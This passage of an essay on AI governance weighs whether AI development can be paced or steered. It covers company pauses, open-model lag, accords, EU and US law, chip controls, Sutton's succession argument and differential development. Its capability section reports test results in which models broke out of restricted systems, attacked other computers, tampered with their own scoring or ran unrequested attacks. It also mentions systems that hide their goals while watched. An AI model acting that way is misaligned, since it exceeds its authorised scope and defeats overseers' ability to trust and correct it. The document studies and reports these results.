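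Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, since a finished model can start earning money at once.

Self-interest explains much of this behaviour. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and business customers are unlikely to want a model that ignores its limits. These cases show that a leading company will sometimes stop for days or weeks without any promise from its rivals, but not that it would give up its lead if only outsiders stood to lose.

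### How much time one company can buy

A company that pauses certainly delays its own models. Whether it delays AI in general depends on how far behind the others are. Suppose the leader would reach some level of capability on a certain date, and the next developer g months later. If the leader pauses for p months and nobody else does, the world reaches that level later by:

delay = min(p, g)

A pause longer than g buys no more time, because the next developer gets there first.

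Open-weight models give one estimate of g. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anybody can download and run them, and nobody can recall them. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. With that gap, if every developer of closed models had paused for six months, as the signatories wanted in 2023, while open developers kept up their pace, the pause would have delayed the frontier by about four months.

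One company stopping alone would achieve far less. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score, shows that the leading companies were close to each other in early 2026.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February | 155.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February | 155.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February | 156.6 |
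| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | Moonshot | 20 April | 151.6 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the top four means little. If OpenAI had withheld its model for a year, customers could have bought a roughly equal one from Anthropic the same day. For a single company, g may be weeks or zero, and the four-month figure is closer to what the leading closed developers could achieve by acting together.

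The figure is uncertain. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Four months may also understate how far ahead the leaders are. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This is possibly because such lags are measured from the first closed model that matched the open one, and better closed models have usually come out since. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier,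 but the best closed model by then scored 60.

Any such lag also reflects how fast followers move when they have leaders to learn from. Followers can read what the leaders publish and train their own models on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. If all the leaders stopped, followers would lose this help and might take much longer than four months to cover the same ground. Nobody knows how much longer, because the leaders have never all stopped at once.

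Other omissions are harder to measure. Developers can tailor a model to public tests, which makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are in ordinary use. Release dates don't account for models that companies have kept to themselves, and the pauses of 2026 mostly affected unreleased models. An open model that matches a closed one on tests may still have much less effect if its developer has too few chips to serve many customers.

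The lag doesn't measure how useful a delay is, either. OpenAI found and repaired some flaws in its own systems within eleven days, but most legislatures would need more than four months to write and pass a law.

### Agreements to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of AI laboratories, the people best placed to see this problem, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed the letter, which the company describes as a call for greater coordination on pacing. Anthropic says that a firm can pace its own work alone, but that pacing the whole field needs both government and industry. It wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

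Each of those adjectives refers to a practical difficulty. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so companies may need government approval before they can slow down together. Each company would also want proof that the others had stopped. A mechanism that left out a strong competitor would achieve little.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Three days later Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.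 ETV Bharat reported that he also pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

The chiefs who agreed with Amodei made a firm promise only on the least demanding step, which was to have evaluators on site. Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they could later supply the proof that a real agreement would need, much as inspectors do for nuclear treaties.

OpenAI's September pause, which began eight days after the essay, was an opportunity to coordinate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th, according to 9to5Google. Both companies had presumably finished most of the work before OpenAI stopped, and no agreement obliged them to wait. Their launches are still a fair indication that a company that pauses alone can expect its competitors to keep launching models, even if they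 have just praised pacing.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the commitments limits how fast a company may train its models. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

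The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

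The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to use their dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of the technology. Sharing it could make both countries' systems safer without slowing either country down, which is probably why both could accept it.

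The promised exchange took place at least in the sense that Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported Trump as saying afterwards that he and Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, from the same day, adds that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

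At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not allow it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for open cooperation. The difference partly reflects their positions, since a country that believes it is ahead has less to gain from common rules than one trying to catch up. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

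### Laws

Unlike accords, laws let governments punish companies that break them. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, require them to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

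The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model from January 2026, took only 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold but scores about 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. The Commission can add a model to the list on other grounds, but it has to make the case itself. Models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing.

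Europe has meanwhile postponed another part of the Act, its duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the start date had moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. Supporters of the change wanted to give companies more time to prepare.

The Act may affect where companies release a model more than whether they build it. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere. But Europe is a large market, and a company that has built a testing process for European customers may find it simpler to use the same process everywhere.

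Most new AI law in the United States comes from the states. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI. Since August 2025 nobody there may offer AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist, and since January 2026 employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate against applicants or workers. None of these laws limits how capable a model may become, and they may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

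### Chips

The United States is trying to use export controls to slow China's AI while leaving its own companies free to develop theirs. In October 2022 it banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the government banned those too. The Trump administration blocked the next version in April 2025, let Nvidia sell it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December 2025 decided to allow a stronger chip, the H200. BigGo Finance reported that the government announced tighter limits again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

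The controls have probably had some effect on timing. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 11 times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well but came out nearly six months later. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The difference might also have other causes, since a later developer can use methods that the first one had to discover, and a firm with less money would have bought fewer chips anyway. Still, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

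Chip controls have two advantages over the other measures. Only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a government can identify which companies to regulate. The controls also don't require the consent of the country they are meant to slow down. But they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless, and they conflict with attempts to win China's trust. They have also changed with almost every round of negotiation since 2025, so Chinese and American companies can't tell how long any version will last.

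If the United States slowed its own companies, these controls would affect how long it could do so before China caught up. Fewer chips in China might mean a longer lag behind the American leaders, and therefore a larger g. The controls would make a pause safer for an American government that wanted one, but the current government has ruled out a pause and uses them to stay ahead.

### The form of the systems and where they are going

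Attempts to steer AI have changed its form more clearly than its timing. The public can no longer buy everything that the leading companies build. In April 2026, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. The company now sells Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block prohibited hacking work, and lets selected partners use Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions. It had tightened its internal controls on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out abilities at the highest danger level in its own framework.

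Developers can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating earned a high score. In later simulations, the model broke out of restricted systems, attacked other organisations' computers and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic tested several of its public models, and the same model before the extra training, in the same cyberattack simulations. None misbehaved to the same degree, so the developers' choice of training tasks made a large difference between otherwise similar systems.

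It is harder to show that a company has made a model safe. OpenAI gave Astra tasks that were very hard or impossible to complete honestly, and left nearby systems as bait. Astra never tried to break into them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of tests. But the UK's AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Astra, and *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the results. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations' tests differ, and a more capable model may just succeed at more of what it attempts. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI changed Astra's behaviour in the situations it had trained and tested for, and that the change did not carry over reliably to others.

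There is much less sign that the goal has changed. The companies that paused did so to continue under better conditions, and OpenAI restated in August that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits everyone. Amodei asked for slower progress towards more capable systems but did not propose that anybody stop short of them. No law in Europe or the American states limits how capable a model may be.

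The nearest thing to a choice about where AI should lead is a pair of agreements on its military use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The second agreement covers much more than the first, but it leaves open what a major action is and whether a soldier who approves a machine's targets in a few seconds counts as involved. Neither country has explained how the other could check that it is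 complying.

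## Does a past without control mean a future without steering?

No leading AI company or major government has given up the goal of more capable AI. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks nobody could give it up for good. He explained his view of succession in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

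Sutton considers succession to AI systems or augmented humans inevitable, and he argues for it in four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

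### Four steps to succession

Sutton is right that nobody speaks for humanity, but people can steer a technology by agreeing about that technology alone, without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of those chemicals has fallen by about 99%. That agreement was easier to reach than one on AI would be, because companies could make substitutes for the chemicals and nobody expected them to decide a war.

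Steering should be easier if researchers work out how intelligence works. Sutton told Patel that people can have children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers will understand the minds they build and can therefore change them. Presumably, designers could then change a mind's goals too. Companies might instead build very capable systems without understanding them, much as the students in Lille built faster wheels without understanding wheels any better. Succession could happen either way, but people would have much less say over it if nobody understood the systems.

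There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go, and its successor AlphaZero was stronger still. But if governments agreed on a limit and enforced it, developers might not build superhuman systems even if they knew how. This step of the argument therefore also relies on Sutton's claim that no common authority exists.

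The step from intelligence to power is the most doubtful. In 2007 the economist Jay Zagorsky compared the test scores of about 7,400 Americans with their finances. He found a correlation of about 0.30 with income and 0.16 with wealth, which means that scores statistically explained about 9% of the differences in income and less than 3% of those in wealth. Sutton could answer that people differ little from each other compared with how far AI might surpass them, and that humans do dominate chimpanzees. That is a good answer, but chimpanzees didn't design humans or decide which ones to copy. AI systems might also manage resources for their owners, as fund managers do for clients who know less about finance. Whether they would keep doing so depends on their goals and on who could replace them, and people can try to influence both.

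Even if all four steps hold, "over time" gives no date. If succession had a constant 1% chance each year, it would have a 63% chance of happening within a century. At 10% a year, the odds would be about the same within a decade. Succession is inevitable at either rate, but at 1% people have generations to prepare. Sutton himself regards today's language models as a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from experience. If he is right, succession may be further off than their progress suggests.

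Succession isn't inevitable at all if the yearly chance falls fast enough. Suppose the chance is 5% in the first year and then shrinks by a tenth every year as safeguards improve. The chance that succession ever happens is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.045) × (1 − 0.0405) × … ≈ 40%

The conclusion would also come true in very different futures, whether people kept power and used AI to think better or AI systems took power and killed everyone. Sutton agrees that some outcomes would be better than others. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, and still wanted to change the direction of AI for people's benefit. These views are consistent because none of the steps concerns what the successors will value.

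### Local goals and good values

Sutton encourages people to welcome succession. He counts the arrival of designed minds as one of the four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. He thinks humanity's record is poor, and that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. So he recommends pursuing local goals, such as the good of one's family, which people can control far better than the universe. He finds it rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go one's own way, because other people want different things and conflict will follow. He also wants change to be voluntary rather than imposed.

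Voluntary change is hard to combine with purely local goals. If Dafoe's theory is right, competition imposes technologies on groups that would rather do without them, so change can be voluntary only if somebody restrains the competition, which families can't do on their own. A rule against forcing succession on others would have to apply everywhere, and would be one of the most demanding rules governments had ever tried to enforce.

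Patel objected that wanting change isn't enough. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what would replace him. Patel then compared AI systems to children. Parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, but they can teach both to be honest and to refuse to do harm, so that they behave decently if they ever gain power. Sutton asked whether there are universal values. Patel didn't think so, but he said parents can still give their children a good education. Sutton accepted the idea of teaching general principles.

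Patel thinks developers could steer AI without controlling it, as parents do with their children. But children are born with human feelings that parents can build on, and an AI system may have nothing similar. Bad training could also affect far more people than a bad upbringing, because a company may run millions of copies of a model. On the other hand, developers can put a model through thousands of simulated situations before they release it, which no parent can do with a child.

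### How far the past is a guide

Anyone who concludes from a past without control that AI can't be steered is assuming that the future will resemble the past. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After n attempts with s successes, the chance of success at the next attempt is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If people had tried to steer ten important technologies and failed every time, the rule would give a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of success with the next. If three of the ten attempts had succeeded, the chance would be a third. The rule assumes that the next attempt is about as difficult as the earlier ones and that the societies making it are equally capable. Most objections to the inference challenge this assumption.

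Assadi points out that for most of history, the technology for a world government that could solve global coordination problems didn't exist. Most of the record therefore comes from societies that could not have tried. A determinist can answer that states have had telephones, aeroplanes and the United Nations since 1945 and still often fail to cooperate. Since they signed a convention on climate change in 1992, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds. This is a fair answer, but it reduces the relevant evidence from thousands of years to about eighty, and those eighty years also include the treaties on ozone and nuclear weapons.

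Assadi suggests that advanced AI could provide some of the missing means of steering. AI systems could enforce rules, would not age, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. But people would have to get the goals right before handing over that much authority. He also thinks choosing the future would take a great deal of knowledge about the long-run consequences of different actions, and he leaves open whether anyone could have it.

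The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Barnett and his co-founders ignore the possibility of agency on a larger scale. Humanity isn't a well-coordinated agent now, but it might become one. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) describe how this could happen. They see history as a series of forces, from physics to biological evolution to culture, each of which produced the next without foresight. People can look ahead, but so far they steer well only on a small or medium scale, such as by organising a mass vaccination campaign. A choice transition would occur if a sufficiently powerful group could foresee and shape new forces, cared about the distant future, and could act together.

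The world falls far short of all three conditions, but Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D consider this a matter of degree. AI could help with each condition. For example, two distrustful governments could share their secrets with an AI negotiator, accept or reject the deal it proposed, and then delete it so that nothing leaked.

A determinist can reply that states took centuries to form, while powerful AI may arrive within years or decades, so better coordination would come too late. *The Choice Transition* also discusses how AI might reduce people's ability to choose. A company today can act on some scruples and survive because its competitors can't expand instantly and are owned and staffed by people with consciences. Businesses run by AI might have neither limit, and might force everyone else to pursue only efficiency and growth. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D still think it very likely that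 somebody will eventually gain the ability to steer. But it might be an immortal dictator or an AI system, and most people would then have no more say than they do now.

Drago rejects the idea that people have never steered technology. One of his examples is the Apollo programme, which took people to the Moon long before any market would have paid for it. According to Drago, Barnett and his co-founders dismiss Apollo as useless. They have a point about how long such efforts last, because nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. But a push that lasts only ten years can have permanent effects. Apollo gave manufacturers of integrated circuits a large early market, and the circuits remained in use after the missions ended.

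The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the view of AI behind the inference. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject technological determinism and describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic new policies. They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, which would give institutions time to influence its effects. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. A determinist could add that a technology can spread slowly and still be unavoidable. Electric motors took some thirty years to replace steam and water power in most American factories, but nearly all factories eventually switched. Slow spread helps people steer a technology only if they use the extra time.

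### Determinism without fatalism

A determinist need not be a fatalist. Determinists believe that earlier causes, which can include people's decisions, settle what happens later, while fatalists believe that something will happen whatever anyone decides. Ancient philosophers discussed this difference through the idle argument, which says that if fate has settled that a sick man will recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he needn't bother. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a determinist, replied that fate might include the doctor's visit as well as the recovery. Laws and safety research could likewise be among the causes that settle how AI develops.

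Barnett and his co-founders expect roughly the same technologies to arrive whatever people choose. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, answers that how an outcome comes about matters even if the outcome is inevitable. Britain was too small to keep a distant empire forever, so America, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, but India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. India's border with Pakistan is still in dispute almost eighty years later, so such differences can last a long time, even if a determinist might say they eventually fade.

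The essay also takes up the image of the stream, pointing out that water tends to flow downhill, yet some has stayed frozen in glaciers for over a million years. The writer doesn't want to stop AI and worries about the people who will die if useful technology comes late. But faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so the writer argues that anyone who wants to speed it up should make the case that the benefits are worth this risk, instead of pretending to be "helplessly caught in the current".

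### The influence that automation could remove

This author worries about AI because of determinism. If the way a society produces wealth largely determines how its rulers treat people, then rulers who no longer need their citizens' work may treat them badly. Economists describe a similar problem, the resource curse, in some countries rich in oil or minerals, where governments can live off the resource and have less reason to please the population.

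*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, develops a broader version of this worry. Institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even people without a vote have some bargaining power. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes raise more than four-fifths of federal revenue, most of it from wages. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had been firing on demonstrators mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Armed drones would carry out such orders unless someone had designed them to refuse.

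AI could take over these roles one at a time, without a sudden breakthrough or any hostile system. Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. A company with few human employees would have less reason to support laws that protect workers, and more money to spend on opposing them.

People have never controlled the development of technology, but they have influenced governments and companies because those institutions depended on them. Nobody planned that dependence, so people may not notice in time that it is disappearing. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider the loss of influence inevitable, but they think preventing it will take substantial research, regulation and international coordination.

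*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The criticism is sound, and it applies equally to Barnett and his co-founders, who make the same assumption but expect a happier result. The resource curse also has exceptions. Norway was a long-established democracy when companies found oil in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of government income if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegians for almost everything except the oil.

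A very rich society could probably afford to support everyone, as people who welcome full automation can reply. But the owners of the machines might not go on paying people who could no longer strike, refuse to fight or take their skills elsewhere.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

Developers often justify their work by saying that if they refused, someone else would build the same system anyway, so refusing would change nothing. How true this is depends partly on how many others could build it. Suppose n companies work independently, and each reaches a given level of capability at an average rate of once in ten years. The average wait until the first one reaches it is 10 ÷ n years.

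| Companies in the race | Average wait | Average wait if one drops out | Result if all drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | Nobody builds it |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | Nobody builds it |
| 10 | 1 year | About 1 year and 6 weeks | Nobody builds it |

If there are ten companies, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would cause a delay of only six weeks. That excuses a company that has many capable rivals and cannot reach an agreement with them, but it does not excuse the whole industry or a government that could regulate all ten.

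For individuals, the excuse is weaker the harder they are to replace. Drago argues that AI companies are short of talent rather than money. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add half a billion more after the researcher refused. A company that offers so much presumably doubts that it could find someone as good. Most engineers are easier to replace, so their refusal would matter less unless many refused together.

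"Someone will build it anyway" also leaves out when they will build it, how carefully, and what they will use it for. Even six weeks could matter if a safeguard was nearly ready. Although Dafoe is interested in large impersonal forces, he told 80,000 Hours that a great deal can depend on the ideas and character of the people in the room at a pivotal moment. This was one of his reasons for joining DeepMind, so he has a motive to believe it. But in 2026 tests, AI systems behaved very differently depending on what their developers had trained them to do, so it does seem to matter who builds a system.

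The same reasoning reduces the credit that safety researchers can claim. Anyone who excuses harmful work because someone else would have done it should discount useful work too. Some safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Dafoe suggests that without them, the market might have produced such methods perhaps two years later, because an assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product.

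### When belief in inevitability fulfils itself

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour could ruin a healthy bank. Depositors who believed the bank would fail withdrew their money, which made it fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief that an AI race is unstoppable could come true in a similar way, but only under certain conditions.

Suppose a company assigns a value of 3 to everyone slowing down, 2 to racing whatever the others do, and 0 to slowing down alone. If it thinks the others will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to it and racing is worth 2, so it should slow down if p is more than two-thirds. If every company puts the probability at 90%, they all slow down, and if every company puts it at 50%, they all race, so in both cases the outcome seems to confirm what they expected.

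Suppose a company could score 4 by racing while the others slowed down. Racing would then be worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, which is always more than 3p. The company would race whatever it believed the others would do, so only a change in the rewards or penalties could stop it. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that they would like to slow down together, which fits the first case, but a company that planned to race would also have reason to say this.

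Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief among American legislators by analysing about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses often treated further development as unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that belief in inevitability led him to this conclusion.

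The hearings show how common such language was, but they are weak evidence of its effect. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the image from Dally. Blumenthal may simply have made a correct forecast. His doubts about a pause did not stop him from proposing, with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023, that developers of the most powerful models should need a licence. Congress didn't adopt the plan.

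Drago finds it suspicious that people who call an outcome inevitable work so hard to bring it about. Marx believed that history would lead to revolution, yet he wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. Mechanize likewise calls full automation inevitable while recruiting engineers to work on it. Calling them inconsistent isn't quite fair, because a determinist can say, as Chrysippus did, that the effort is part of how the outcome comes about. But a determinist who says this admits that the outcome depends on people's efforts, and engineers who accept the argument can reasonably decide to work on something else.

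### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, workers have learned skills, and customers have formed habits, so change is slow and expensive. Winner made part of the same point that year when he wrote, in a passage Leach quotes, that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology.

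Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how little people can know early on. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they think laws against the catastrophic dangers of advanced AI would be premature because anything done now would aim at the wrong targets. They compare the situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

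People sometimes know enough to act early on a dangerous technology but lack the power to do so. Public health experts warned in 1925 that lead in petrol could poison people, soon after oil companies began adding it. The companies disputed the danger, and for decades they had more money than their critics and research that supported them. Cars everywhere came to depend on leaded fuel, and the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021.

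Rough arithmetic suggests how delay could help with the dilemma. Suppose people's understanding of a technology grows steadily from nothing to complete over 20 years, while their freedom to change it shrinks from complete to nothing over 10. If their influence is the product of the two, then after t years it is:

t/20 × (1 − t/10)

Influence peaks after 5 years, at 12.5%. If the technology spread half as fast, so that the freedom to change it lasted 20 years, influence would peak after 10 years, at 25%. Learning twice as fast would also double the peak. Real technologies don't follow straight lines, but the example shows why slower adoption and faster research can both make steering easier, even if neither changes which technology eventually arrives.

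Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has released. Dafoe similarly thinks that before making large investments in infrastructure, people should ask whether the spending will make it harder to choose another path later.

### Building the protection first

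Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. It is compatible with much of what determinists say, since it doesn't require anyone to give up a technology for good. It also makes early ignorance less of a problem, because people can often prepare for a danger without knowing exactly what form it will take.

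Dafoe's best example is the seatbelt. He told 80,000 Hours that people could, in principle, have developed it before the car and had it ready when cars began to spread. Instead, Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, more than seventy years after the first petrol cars. But invention alone would not have been enough. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, but no state made adults wear them until New York did in 1984.

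Another kind of protection is a countermeasure, such as a vaccine. Before covid, American researchers studying a related disease, MERS, had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, Moderna used this knowledge to design its vaccine within days. The researchers only had to foresee that another dangerous coronavirus might appear, not covid itself. A third kind of protection is a cleaner or safer substitute, such as solar power in place of coal.

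Despite these examples, Dafoe sees two difficulties. The first is finding two viable paths, so that a little extra effort could decide between them. Companies are eager to find the next workable technology, so a path that looks promising has probably already attracted investors, and a path without investors may not work. The second is foreseeing where each path leads. People have seldom managed to predict either the later technologies that a path would make possible or their indirect effects on society.

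Suppose that choosing the better path would gain as much as choosing the worse one would lose. If v is the probability that both paths are viable, and q is the probability of picking the better one, the expected gain as a share of what is at stake is:

v × (2q − 1)

If v is 30% and q is 70%, the expected gain is 12%. If q is 50%, the expected gain is zero, however much anyone spends. Protective technologies do better than grand plans for an alternative future mainly because their q is higher. Seat belts, for example, save many thousands of lives a year, even if safer cars encourage drivers to take more risks, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975.

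Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought AI safety avoids much of the difficulty because companies already want systems that do what users ask, so nobody has to choose between separate paths to safe and unsafe AI. Safety researchers only want more of this than the market would supply. Dafoe agreed that safety research is a very good investment, but pointed out that market demand makes the extra work less valuable. Safety work can also backfire. Human feedback made chatbots more obedient and therefore easier to sell, which may have sped up the development of the more dangerous systems that worried safety researchers.

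He therefore recommends work that the market would not do in time. A company will quickly notice an assistant that ignores instructions, because customers complain. It may not notice a system that hides its real goals and behaves well whenever anyone is watching, and such a system could keep selling well. By the time customers had reason to demand a test for this deception, it might be too late to develop one.

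Dafoe also wants developers to work early on AI systems that cooperate well. He fears that even systems that obey their operators perfectly could do great harm if those operators are in conflict. In the 2010 stock market flash crash, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out huge sums, though no trader intended it. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too suddenly. Armies whose AI systems respond to each other within seconds would need a similar way to stop them, and would have to agree on it before a crisis.
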